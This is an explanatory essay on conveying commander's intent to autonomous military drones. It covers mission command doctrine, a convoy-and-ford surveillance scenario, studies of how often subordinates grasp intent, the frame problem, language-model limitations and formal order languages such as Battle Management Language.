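# Conveying commander's intent to autonomous military systems

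## What commander's intent is and what it asks of a subordinate

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, the key tasks a force must carry out, and the end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. Commanders write it so that subordinates can keep acting usefully when the plan no longer fits events. Armed forces developed the practice for people, but some officers and engineers now want to extend it to autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions for part of a mission. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the statement contains and what a human subordinate does with it.

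### The parts of the statement

The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), takes its definition of commander's intent from joint American doctrine. The intent is a "clear and concise expression" of purpose and end state, and it should help subordinates get the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned." The purpose explains how the unit's operation serves the headquarters above it, so it is broader than the reason for a single mission. The end state covers the commander's own force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

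The Army also includes key tasks in the commander's intent. These are the activities that the force as a whole must carry out to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground or having some effect on the enemy. Commanders give the purpose of each task. The statement of intent should fit in a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. Commanders write it themselves and, when they can, deliver it face to face so that listeners can clear up doubts immediately.

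Other forces divide the statement differently. NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, *AJP-3*, prescribes no format but lists a purpose and one or more objectives as the usual contents. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the minimum for a commander's first version also includes the risks the commander will and will not accept. U.S. Marines have long used purpose, method and end state, and an article in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) gives a fictional example. The purpose is to restore the border of a country called Blueland. The method is to manoeuvre through gaps against two named armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. In the end state, the enemy group is beaten and friendly forces are on the border, ready to advance further if ordered.

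An officer can work with any of these formats, but the choice matters more for a machine because some parts of an intent statement become outdated sooner than others. According to the Marine Corps Association article, the "why" continues to guide action while the "how" and the "what" may change. If one of those armoured brigades withdraws overnight, part of the method is obsolete, but the border still needs to be restored.

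Unfortunately, the parts of commander's intent that go out of date are also the easiest to load into a computer. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers key tasks the most important component for unmanned systems because they are discrete and well defined. They are somewhat less well defined than this suggests. In the Army's definition, a key task belongs to the whole force and is not a specified task for any one unit, so a subordinate still has to work out which share of it to take on. The drones in Corbett's illustration carry lists of areas to search and targets to look for, which are closer to ordinary assigned tasks than to intent.

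### Orders and rules of engagement

Commander's intent is part of a military order, which a commander uses to assign tasks, allocate resources and delegate authority. In the American format, an order has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal). A task in the order specifies who does what, when, where and why, but circumstances can make any of those details wrong by the time the unit arrives. The unit then relies on the intent to decide what to do.

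Rules of engagement are directives from higher authority that set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They limit how a commander may pursue the purpose, and the commander does not control them. NATO planners who think they need different rules have to request them from the headquarters above, and they are also limited by international law, the mandate and the caveats of the nations that contribute troops. A subordinate therefore may not break the rules, even to reach the end state. Intent and rules overlap somewhat, since NATO also wants the intent to include a clear statement on protecting civilians. But the difference matters to anyone building an autonomous system. The system can achieve the purpose to a greater or lesser degree, but it must check every plan against the rules and reject any that breaks them.

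### Mission command and disciplined initiative

Commander's intent is part of mission command, a way of commanding in which superiors set the result and explain the reason for it, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mission command descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), which Helmuth von Moltke promoted as chief of the general staff and which the German army wrote into its regulations in 1888.

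The U.S. Army names seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. These principles depend on each other. A commander can leave the choice of method only to a competent subordinate who sees the situation in roughly the same way. Mission orders leave the method open by stating the result and omitting the procedure. Trust has to be mutual, because a subordinate who expects punishment for an honest mistake will wait for permission even when the orders leave the method open.

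Armed forces do not agree on the full list of principles. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares those of NATO and five national forces, and commander's intent is the only one that all five national forces share. No force gives subordinates absolute freedom. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022), calls mission command a form of decentralised decision-making that remains "responsive to superior direction." The Australian Defence Force, in *ADF-P-0 Command*, has moved away from a single concept of mission command towards command on a spectrum. American commanders also vary how closely they control subordinates from one phase of an operation to the next. They closely control a river crossing under fire, because many units must act in close sequence, but allow much more freedom in a pursuit.

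Disciplined initiative is the principle that matters most for machines. In the U.S. Army, it means that subordinates follow their orders and the plan until they realise these no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. The Army requires this. Before departing from an order, subordinates consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they call the commander first. If they cannot get through, or the opportunity will be gone before an answer comes, they must depart from the order. If they are unsure whether to call or act, the Army wants them to act, as long as they can do so within the intent. When high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions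 they found, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. The Army credits them with much of the operation's success.

A subordinate can fail this standard by sticking to a plan that no longer works or by abandoning one that still does. The word "disciplined" applies to the second failure. A machine that improvised every time its picture of the battlefield changed slightly would fall short as surely as one that never improvised.

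A subordinate has to know the higher commander's intent to judge whether an action furthers it. Armies therefore nest their intents so that each level's purpose serves the purpose of the level above, and commanders explain these links to their subordinates. The U.S. Army's norm is that subordinates understand the intent two levels up. The intent one level up gives the reason for their task. If that reason no longer holds, they need to know the larger purpose it served, which is the intent two levels up.

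### Machines that have lost their operator

For most of the history of drones, none of this mattered much because a person was flying them. Jamming has changed that. The small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine need an operator to steer them all the way to the target, so a jammer that disrupts the radio link makes them useless. Corbett's article for the Modern War Institute cites reports that drones account for two-thirds of Russia's daily losses, so both sides have strong reasons to attack the link and to protect it. Militaries can counter jamming by connecting the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable, or by letting the drone continue on its own.

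A lieutenant who loses radio contact still has years of training, a memory of the briefing and a fair idea of what the battalion commander would say. A machine has only its sensors and whatever people put into it before launch. If that doesn't include the purpose of the mission, nobody can send it while contact is lost. How people can specify a purpose depends on how the machine chooses its actions, and three designs account for most cases.

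The simplest method is the pre-programmed mission plan. A person writes down waypoints, timings, things to look for and a few conditional instructions (if the link drops, fly home), and the machine executes them. Corbett writes that most autonomous systems already in the field are of this sort, needing a rigid plan and unable to change their tasks without a human. Only the planner knows the mission's purpose, and it affects the machine only through the contingencies the planner anticipated.

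A second design uses a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, usually a trained neural network. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and let the system practise in simulation. After each batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike a fixed plan, a policy can respond to situations that nobody listed. But the engineers had to express the purpose as a score, perhaps months before the mission, and the aircraft usually carries only the tendencies that the formula produced, not the formula itself.

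The newest of the three designs uses a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, as the planner. The model receives an instruction in ordinary words, a description of the situation and a list of commands the vehicle can execute, and it writes a sequence of those commands. Conventional software then flies the vehicle. This is the only one of the three designs in which a commander could supply the intent on the day, more or less as written, though the resulting plan may not follow it. If the model runs in a distant data centre, jamming can cut the link and stop the planning, so a vehicle that must keep planning without a link needs a model small enough to run on board.

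Real systems mix these designs. For example, a language model may choose the task, a trained policy may fly the manoeuvre, and a fixed rule may bring the aircraft home when its battery is low.

### The bridge and the ford

Suppose a battalion wants to get a supply convoy over a bridge by 06:00. Its reconnaissance platoon orders three surveillance drones to watch the north road, the expected enemy approach, and report. In the American format, an intent for the operation might consist of a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose would be to get the convoy over the bridge safely by 06:00. The key tasks would be to find any enemy force that could reach the crossing and to warn the battalion early enough to respond. The end state would be the convoy across the bridge, with no enemy in a position to attack it.

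The intents here are nested. The drones' task is to watch a road. The platoon's purpose, one level up, is to give early warning, and the battalion's purpose, two levels up, is to get the convoy across.

Then a column of enemy vehicles turns off before it reaches the watched stretch and heads for a ford, a shallow place where it can cross the river and come at the bridge from the side. One drone detects the turn at the edge of its camera's view. At about the same time, the enemy jams the radio link.

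If the drones follow the order literally, all three keep circling above the empty north road. This complies with the wording of the order, and they have nothing to report. The battalion may well take their silence as good news and send the convoy forward.

A competent human scout would see that the road mattered only because the enemy was likely to use it. To serve the commander's purpose, one drone might follow the column towards the ford while another stays over the road in case the move is a feint or the enemy has split its force. The third might fly back until it is clear of the jamming and deliver the warning. The battalion can then decide whether to hold the convoy, reroute it or send someone to block the ford. The drones have changed only where they look and how they report.

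To produce the second response without help, a machine would need four things that the first does not require.

An autonomous system would need the commander's purpose in a form that affects which action it picks. A text file on board with the words "get the convoy over safely" has no effect if the software that chooses waypoints never uses it.

The system would need a model of the situation good enough to connect the purpose to what the camera shows. Vehicles near a ford are worth reporting as a threat to the convoy only if they can cross there, the far bank leads to the bridge, they could arrive before the convoy is over, and the battalion does not already know about them. Jensen and Kwon (2025) set a similar condition in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*. They write that a soldier could express intent to an autonomous swarm as long as the algorithm shared "a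 common set of contextual reference points" with the soldier, which is a lot to require.

The system would need to account for its limits. The ford may lie in a neighbouring unit's airspace or under the path of friendly artillery. The battery may not last for the return flight. If the drones carried weapons, they would not be authorised to attack the column merely because destroying it would serve the purpose very well.

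Finally, it would need a way to judge its own uncertainty, because different actions call for different degrees of confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwarned attack on the convoy does 20 units of harm, moving one drone off the road does 1, and a warning that halts the convoy does 8. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicles really are an enemy column bound for the ford. If each action would avert the attack completely, it is worth taking when *p* × 20 exceeds the harm it does. Moving the drone is therefore worthwhile once *p* passes 5 percent, and halting the convoy only above 40 percent. At 20 percent, the machine should send the drone to look but not yet halt the convoy. A machine that reports "enemy vehicles" with no usable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong cannot tell these cases apart. A machine whose estimates are badly off can't either. If it puts *p* at 90 percent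 for what turn out to be farm trucks, it will halt the convoy and miss 06:00 while trying to follow the commander's intent.

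## What an order leaves unsaid: tacit context and the frame problem

A competent human scout would do better than a drone that keeps watching an empty road while the enemy crosses the river elsewhere. But human subordinates also misread their commanders, and more often than the doctrine of mission command suggests. The standard for a machine therefore depends on how well people carry out a commander's intent in practice and how much they rely on things nobody told them.

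### Explicit and implicit intent

Tacit context is what the commander and subordinate both take for granted and the order does not state. Canadian defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann made it central to their theory of command. They define intent as "an aim or purpose along with all of its associated connotations" and split it into explicit and implicit intent. Explicit intent is whatever the commander communicates openly, in the written order, at the briefing or in answer to a question. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves out to save time but expects everyone to understand.

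*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) describes an image of intent as an iceberg, with explicit intent as the small part above the water. A chapter in *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008) divides the part below the water into layers. The personal layer comes from someone's own experience, the military layer from doctrine and tradition, and the cultural layer from social norms and moral values. A lieutenant guarding a convoy's river crossing may know from experience that this battalion commander would rather be late than lose a truck. The lieutenant is also trained to report enemy contact, even without an order to do so. And the lieutenant would not drive refugees off the bridge to keep to a timetable, even though nobody has forbidden it.

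In their chapter, David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski accept the distinction, but they point out that nobody has shown the deeper layers to be larger and more influential, as Pigeau and McCann draw them. The layers also affect each other, so it can be hard to say which one a given belief belongs to.

A commander can pass on explicit intent in a meeting, but people learn implicit intent over years of schooling, training and watching colleagues. A newly delivered drone lacks this background, much of which people absorb without anyone trying to teach it.

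In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann use an example from industry to show how much depends on what orders leave unstated. Unions that want to slow production can tell their members to work to rule, which means doing only what their written duties require. This works because the rules never covered the many small problems that workers normally solve out of good will. A machine that has only explicit orders is always limited in this way.

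### What commanders write down

The obvious remedy for leaving so much unstated is to state more of it. In the early 1990s, the American decision-making researcher Gary Klein worked with colleagues and experienced officers to find out what a statement of intent should contain. They examined 35 statements that U.S. Army officers had written during brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center, and Klein listed seven components. The right-hand column below gives each component for the convoy at the bridge.

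| Component in Klein's list | What it might contain for the convoy |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | The brigade needs the supplies to attack at noon |
| Mission objective (image of the desired outcome) | The convoy is across, with no enemy in a position to attack it |
| Plan sequence | Drones launch at 04:00; the convoy leaves at 05:00 |
| Rationale for the plan | The north road is the enemy's fastest route to the bridge |
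| Key decisions | Whether to hold the convoy if an enemy force appears |
| Anti-goals (outcomes the commander does not want) | A fight that wrecks the bridge |
| Constraints and considerations | Drones stay out of the neighbouring unit's airspace |

The rationale for an order matters a lot for a machine. If a drone's software has the reason for watching a road as well as the instruction to watch it, the software can in principle check whether that reason still holds.

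Klein then counted how many of the 35 statements contained each component. The desired outcome appeared in 34. Higher-level goals appeared in only eight, although the Army expects subordinates to understand the intent two levels up. More than a third of all the content described the plan, which the rest of the order already covers. Klein thought the higher-level goals might be missing because nobody in the exercise was playing the headquarters above the brigade.

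Stewart suspects that national habits also play a part. The mission's purpose came third in importance among eight components in a survey of 76 Australian officers, and fourth in a British survey of 103 military personnel. Another researcher asked 30 British and 30 American army officers what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and about 30 percent chose the task. But these surveys recorded opinions, while Klein counted what officers actually wrote. British and Australian officers might also leave the purpose out of an order they write when tired.

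A longer statement of intent is not necessarily better. One American brigade commander at the National Training Center wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, answered in effect that if this unit failed, the main force would not get through. The battalion commander could have used that one sentence to judge almost any change of plan.

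### How often subordinates get it right

Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested what happens to a commander's intent when a plan breaks down. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders. Each also gave the battalion commander a backbrief, a restatement of the mission and plan meant to expose misunderstandings.

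An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent gave enough information to guide a response to both reports. The battalion commanders described how they expected each company commander to respond, the company commanders gave their own answers, and the battalion commanders compared those answers with their expectations.

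Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 episodes, or 53 percent. Shattuck discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the matching answer by coincidence. In the other three, the answers were substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines." That left 11 matches, or 34 percent of the 32 episodes.

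Stewart objects that Shattuck measured whether subordinates chose the commander's own solution, when mission command only requires them to stay within the commander's intent. I would therefore put the three "right lines" cases back.

That gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 mismatches may also have been acceptable, but nobody asked the battalion commanders about them. So 34 percent is roughly how often a company commander correctly guessed what the battalion commander was thinking. How often company commanders stayed within the intent is unknown, but probably higher.

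The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 53 percent would run from about 36 to 70 percent. The episodes were not independent, because only four people judged them.

The reasons for the mismatches are more informative than the rate. Company commanders who matched the intent had referred to the order's statement of intent, and those who failed generally had not. Some who failed stuck to their assigned mission even when a nearby event endangered the larger goal, much as a drone might keep circling over the north road. Others waited for more information before acting. In some cases the two levels disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

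The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the length of service made no visible difference. This fits poorly with the theory that people build up implicit intent by working together, although sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Other experiments also found that people had mixed success in understanding a commander's intent. In a multinational exercise that Stewart reviews in Stouffer and Farley's book, more than 100 participants judged whether statements fitted the commander's intent. They were right 70 percent of the time, but the questions were true-or-false, and the researchers thought they did too little to probe implicit intent. Participants from countries where English is not the main language did worse but were just as confident. In an Australian experiment, three subordinate commanders largely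 agreed with each other about how to respond to one scenario, but their superior disagreed with all of them.

A machine therefore does not have to understand its commander's intent perfectly to do as well as a person. But machines may be more likely to make the same error at the same time. If four company commanders each had an independent 50 percent chance of misreading an intent, all four would misread it about 6 percent of the time. Four drones with the same error rate, running identical software on identical data, would all misread it 50 percent of the time. Human errors are not fully independent either, as the Australian case shows, so the real difference is smaller, but it is still likely to matter when a commander sends out a hundred copies of one program.

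### The frame problem

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unstated context when they tried to write down what a machine needs to know before it can act. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were working on programs that would prove in formal logic that a sequence of actions reaches a goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number, dials it and gets into conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as a premise.

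The frame problem, in its original form, is the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which someone paints a red object blue inside a house, then moves it to the garden. Given one rule for what painting does and another for what moving does, it follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add frame axioms, which state that moving does not affect colour and painting does not affect position.

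With A actions and F facts, a programmer may need up to about A × F of these frame axioms. Suppose a drone's planner has 20 actions and 300 facts, and each action changes three facts. Of the 20 × 300 = 6,000 action-fact pairs, 60 involve a change, and each of the other 5,940 needs an axiom that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Adding another such action means writing 297 more axioms.

Raymond Reiter published an efficient answer in 1991. He organised the rules by fact instead of by pair. Let *do(a, s)* be the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Each fact *F* then gets one successor-state axiom:

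$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big)$$

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which an action makes *F* true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which it makes *F* false. So *F* holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. For example, drone 1 is watching the north road after an action if the action sent it there, or if it was already there and the action did not send it away. Switching on another drone's camera does neither, so nobody has to mention it. The planner needs 300 of these axioms instead of 5,940, along with 20 rules for when each action is possible and some bookkeeping.

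A shorter list does not necessarily reduce computation. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the representational problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the inferential problem, which they do not. A planner considering a sequence of 50 actions may have to carry each of the 300 facts through every step, which makes 15,000 checks even though almost nothing changed. Thielscher instead writes rules that update the whole state by specifying only what changes.

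Other researchers let the program assume that things stay the same unless it has evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such defaults, because a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. The defaults also proved hard to get right. In the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires at a victim. A program using simple defaults could not rule out that the gun had become unloaded during the wait, because that violated no more defaults than the victim's death did. Researchers eventually found several workable methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved."

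That solution is of limited help to a commander because a successor-state axiom works only if the programmer has listed everything that can change the fact. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic version of this logic cannot represent hidden outside actions or two actions at once, among other limits. An enemy column turning off towards a ford is one such outside action. Researchers have extended the logic to cover simultaneous actions and uncertain effects, but somebody still has to decide which events to include.

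McCarthy and Hayes saw this difficulty in the telephone example. Someone may have torn out the page, the number may be out of date, or the telephone system may be out of order, and however many exceptions the programmer lists, there could always be another. They suggested rules that hold "normally," which would let a program reach a probable conclusion unless it had information to the contrary. Military orders also depend on an unstated "normally," so an order to cross the bridge by 06:00 means that the convoy should do so under normal circumstances.

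### Which facts matter

Philosophers broadened the frame problem into the question of how a person or machine can tell which facts are relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a story about three robots, which *global workspace beats frame problem* (Conscious Entities, 2010) retells briefly. The first robot has to rescue a wagon from a room with a bomb in it, but the bomb is on the wagon and the robot pulls both out together. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is busy with another useless proof, when the bomb goes off. The third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it is still identifying the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

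Jerry Fodor thought the frame problem was central to what thinking is. In his view, anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to any question, so no one can pick out the relevant facts in advance. He called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." A lieutenant at the bridge might suddenly need to consider last week's rainfall, because it determines whether trucks can get through the ford.

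Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for relevance do not help, because relevance depends on context. Taking a cup from a cupboard matters differently when a robot is making tea than when it is cleaning the cupboard. To apply the right rules, the machine must first recognise its context. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of the situation, which requires a wider context, and so on without end.

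The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a computer fast enough to look through everything would still not solve the problem Fodor raised, because the hard part is working out what to search for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has chosen those terms.

Drew McDermott replied more convincingly in 1987 that people do not solve the problem either. They overlook consequences all the time, as beginners at chess discover, and a machine that stops checking for consequences at a sensible point may do about as well. Shattuck's company commanders are good evidence for this view. Fodor answered that it does not explain where that point is. His objection is fair against a theory of the mind, but an engineer may be content with a stopping point that works often enough. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*,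 goes further and regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to one another.

For autonomous systems, a lot depends on how narrow the mission is. Even the critics accept that classical programs did well in small worlds such as chess, where the programmer knows in advance which facts could matter. Watching a road is a fairly small world, and a good team could probably list most of the relevant facts. Unlike a chess opponent, though, the enemy is free to do things that are not on the list, and benefits from doing so. (Whether a machine can notice that this has happened is a separate question.)

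People also cannot list everything they know, however long they have. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. A commander could state most of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent if someone asked, but asking does not draw out tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. An experienced scout who feels that a village is too quiet may not be able to name what is missing, and so cannot write a rule for a drone.

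### What language models change

For decades, researchers who wanted a machine to have common sense had to write the facts down by hand. Large language models instead learn from enormous amounts of text. They pick up regularities that no single author stated as a rule, such as that trucks are heavy, that heavy vehicles can cross a river at a shallow enough ford, and that people guarding a bridge would want to know about the ford.

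The models also handle relevance without the frame axioms or relevance rules of classical programs. In the standard design, the network assigns a weight to each earlier word in its input when it processes a new one, and training adjusts how it assigns these weights. A briefing of 10,000 words contains tens of millions of pairs of words, which a modern chip can process quickly. This greatly weakens the worry that a machine could never consider everything at once. But the model may still give weight to the wrong things, and some philosophers had argued well before chatbots that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

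In 2025, Chenyang Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied prompts that leave requirements out. Models met an unstated requirement 41.1 percent of the time, but incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. An armed force that updates its software would have to check again whether the new version meets the requirements its orders leave unstated.

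Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang built QuestBench, a test in which a model gets problems that each lack one necessary fact and must choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but got only 40 to 50 percent right on logic and planning problems, and they sometimes had trouble choosing the question even when they could solve the complete problem. A drone that can send only one short message before it is jammed needs a similar skill. It would have to ask whether a ford is passable, for example, rather than what colour the trucks are.

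Philippe Laban and colleagues tested language models on instructions that arrive in pieces over a conversation, as commanders' orders often do. Across six kinds of task, the models performed an average of 39 percent worse than when they received the full instruction at the start. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message. The models tended to commit to an early guess about what the user wanted and then failed to recover from it.

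Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all three tests, so current systems probably do better than these figures suggest. The tests also used written tasks with known answers, and none involved a commander. I take them mainly as evidence of where the difficulties lie.

### Three gaps

The unstated part of an order includes general knowledge, local knowledge and judgement of what matters, and progress on them is very uneven.

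General knowledge is what most competent adults or soldiers know, such as that vehicles need fuel, that a bridge can collapse, and that silence from a patrol may be bad news. Language models have given machines most of this knowledge, at least about things that people write about. A small aircraft that has lost its link has less of it, because a model that fits on board usually stores less than one in a data centre. Machines also have less of the tacit knowledge Polanyi described, which people can't fully put into words, though a network can learn some of it from examples without anyone having to state it.

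Local knowledge is specific to one unit, one commander and one day. A system cannot learn from any amount of public text that the commander said yesterday to keep the bridge intact for the tanks on Thursday, or that the replacement drones are late, so losing one today would matter more than usual.

A small change in local knowledge can reverse the right decision. In the convoy example, a halt did 8 units of harm against 20 for an unwarned attack, which put the threshold for halting at a 40 percent chance of attack. The harm from a halt depends on what the supplies are for. If the brigade has postponed its own attack until the evening, a halt may do only 2 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 10 percent. A drone that estimates a 20 percent chance of an attack on the convoy should now call for a halt, although with the same camera image and general knowledge it should not have done so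 before the postponement.

This gap can close as far as people are willing to record the context behind an order and give the machine access to it. A model can read a whole day's orders, messages and meeting notes before launch, but what commanders say in corridors may go unrecorded. Staffs may also not want to load all of that material into an aircraft that the enemy could capture, and the machine receives no further context once the link fails.

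Judgement of what matters is the ability to weigh facts when nobody has said how important each one is. Suppose the column at the ford has refugees walking alongside it. The order doesn't mention refugees, the commander never discussed them, and the drone has to decide whether to report first on the threat or on the civilians. A good lieutenant would guess reasonably what the commander would want. A language model can also produce a sensible-sounding answer, and it may often be a good one, but there is less evidence on this gap than on the others. The QuestBench results suggest that in 2025 models could know how to solve a problem and still fail to identify the fact the solution depended on.

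Shattuck's design would be a good way to measure it. Researchers could give a language model and the company commanders the same battalion order and the same disrupted situations, then show the battalion commander all the answers without revealing who or what produced them. They should ask both whether each answer falls within the intent and whether it matches what the commander would have done.

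## Formal languages for stating intent

Much of the local knowledge behind an order never reaches a machine because nobody records it in a form that software can use. Engineers tried to fix this by writing orders in formal languages, years before language models could read an order. A formal language has a fixed vocabulary and fixed rules for combining words, so a program can split a statement into parts with known roles and check it against other statements. Each word also has one definition, which would prevent disagreements like the one over "delay" in Shattuck's experiment, at least between machines.

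### Who, what, where, when and why

Battle Management Language is the best known of these languages. Its developers described it in 2001 as "the unambiguous language used to command and control forces and equipment." The same message was meant to work for a staff's planning software, a simulator and a robot. Without a common language, someone has to re-enter the order for each of them.

A statement in the language answers five questions: who is doing what, where, when and why. Officers know these questions from ordinary orders, but *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that a machine needs more precise answers. "Where" could mean the place a drone flies over or the place it looks at, and a drone can watch the north road from a kilometre away. The detail needed for "what" depends on the recipient. A unit that can plan for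 itself needs only the name of the task, which is how *Auftragstaktik* works, while a robot that cannot plan may need every action split into steps it can execute.

A human driver told "do not cross phase line alpha" (a line on the map for coordinating movement) treats the prohibition as a limit on everything else they do, but in messages between machines, somebody has to enter it as a separate task.

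Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade turned the five questions into a fuller grammar, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. Hieb and Schade (2007) wanted orders that software could process automatically but that were still expressive enough to convey a commander's goals. In their grammar the verb determines which other entries a statement needs, much as "give" in English needs a giver, a gift and a recipient. An order also names the organisation that issued it, and a label lets other statements refer back to it. In simplified form, the order to the drones at the bridge might look like this:

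```
observe | from Recon-Platoon | to Drones-1-2-3 | at North-Road
start 04:00 | end 06:00 | in-order-to warn Battalion | label T1
```

The entry after "in-order-to" matters most for commander's intent. If it refers to a larger task, and that task refers to a still larger one, a program can search the nested intent by following the links from the watched road up to the battalion's purpose. But to determine whether watching the road still serves that purpose, the program also needs a model of how the task contributes to it.

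### From the end state back to the order

Per Gustavsson, a researcher at the Swedish defence company Saab, worked with Hieb and others on such a model, the Operations Intent and Effects Model. In it, a decision-maker perceives an initial state and forms an intent that includes an end state. Effects produce the end state, actions cause the effects, and an order describes the actions. Planners work backwards from the end state to the order. At the bridge, a staff would start with the goal of getting a convoy safely across, decide that the battalion needs early warning, choose surveillance to provide it, and write an order for it.

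In 2008 Gustavsson, Hieb and three colleagues proposed a rule for the contents of the intent itself. Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, gives it in this form:

$$CI \rightarrow (\text{Expanded Purpose})\;(\text{Key Tasks})\;[\text{End State}]\;(\text{Expressives})^{*}$$

CI stands for commander's intent, and the arrow means "consists of." In linguists' grammars, round brackets normally mark optional parts, and an asterisk marks a part that may appear any number of times. On that reading, only the end state is required, so a statement with no purpose would pass the grammar check. Klein likewise found that officers rarely left out the desired outcome but often left out the higher-level goals.

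The expanded purpose explains what the operation is for beyond its immediate mission. Key tasks and end state have their usual doctrinal meanings. Expressives, the new part, record a commander's style, including experience, risk-taking, use of power and force, diplomacy, ethics, creativity and unorthodox behaviour. They were meant to put in writing some of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent, so that either subordinates could read it or a staff could predict how a commander would act.

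In Gustavsson's example, an enemy company's mortars threaten an airport. The planner can use either a mechanised infantry company or two Gripen fighter jets, and can try to destroy, disrupt or divert the enemy. Each option has an illustrative chance of suppressing the mortar fire.

| Action against the enemy company | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
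| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A planner that maximised only the chance of success would send the jets to destroy the company. If the commander's entry for power and force is "low," the planner should favour disrupting or diverting the enemy, which doctrine rates as less violent. The best remaining option is to disrupt the enemy with infantry, which has a 60 percent chance of success, 30 percentage points lower than sending the jets. The entry "low" does not specify whether the commander would accept that reduction. A commander who generally avoids force might still send the jets if the mortars were about to hit a hospital.

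Translating the end state into the grammar can also change what it means. In Gustavsson's plain-language version, direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars "can not affect the airport." The formal version requires, roughly, that there be no report of mortar fire there from a certain time. It omits missiles and direct fire, perhaps only to keep the example short. More seriously, the condition now depends on what has been reported rather than on what the enemy can do. A mortar crew that is in range but saving its ammunition satisfies the formal version and violates the original, as does one that jams the observers' radios and then opens fire.

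### Adding authority, tests and priorities

A machine whose plan has failed needs information about the commander's intent, the rules that apply and whether it has the authority to change the plan. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, argue that organisations almost always handle these three kinds of information separately, and that this is a common cause of failure. Their proposed language, RECITAL, joins rules of engagement, commander's intent and transfer of authority. It borrows the 2008 rule for the intent. To work out who needs which information, McDermott and Folds use a safety method that treats an organisation as layers of controllers, each sending commands down and getting feedback from below.

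The military scenario is a hunt for sea mines. A drone working with the warship USS *Coronado* fails, and the crew has to borrow an unfamiliar experimental aircraft from the USS *San Diego* and return it at an agreed point. The borrowed aircraft can find and neutralise mines automatically, so the crew has to quickly settle who controls it, recheck the rules of engagement and revise the plan. The proposed interface offers the relevant information at six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to the complete logs.

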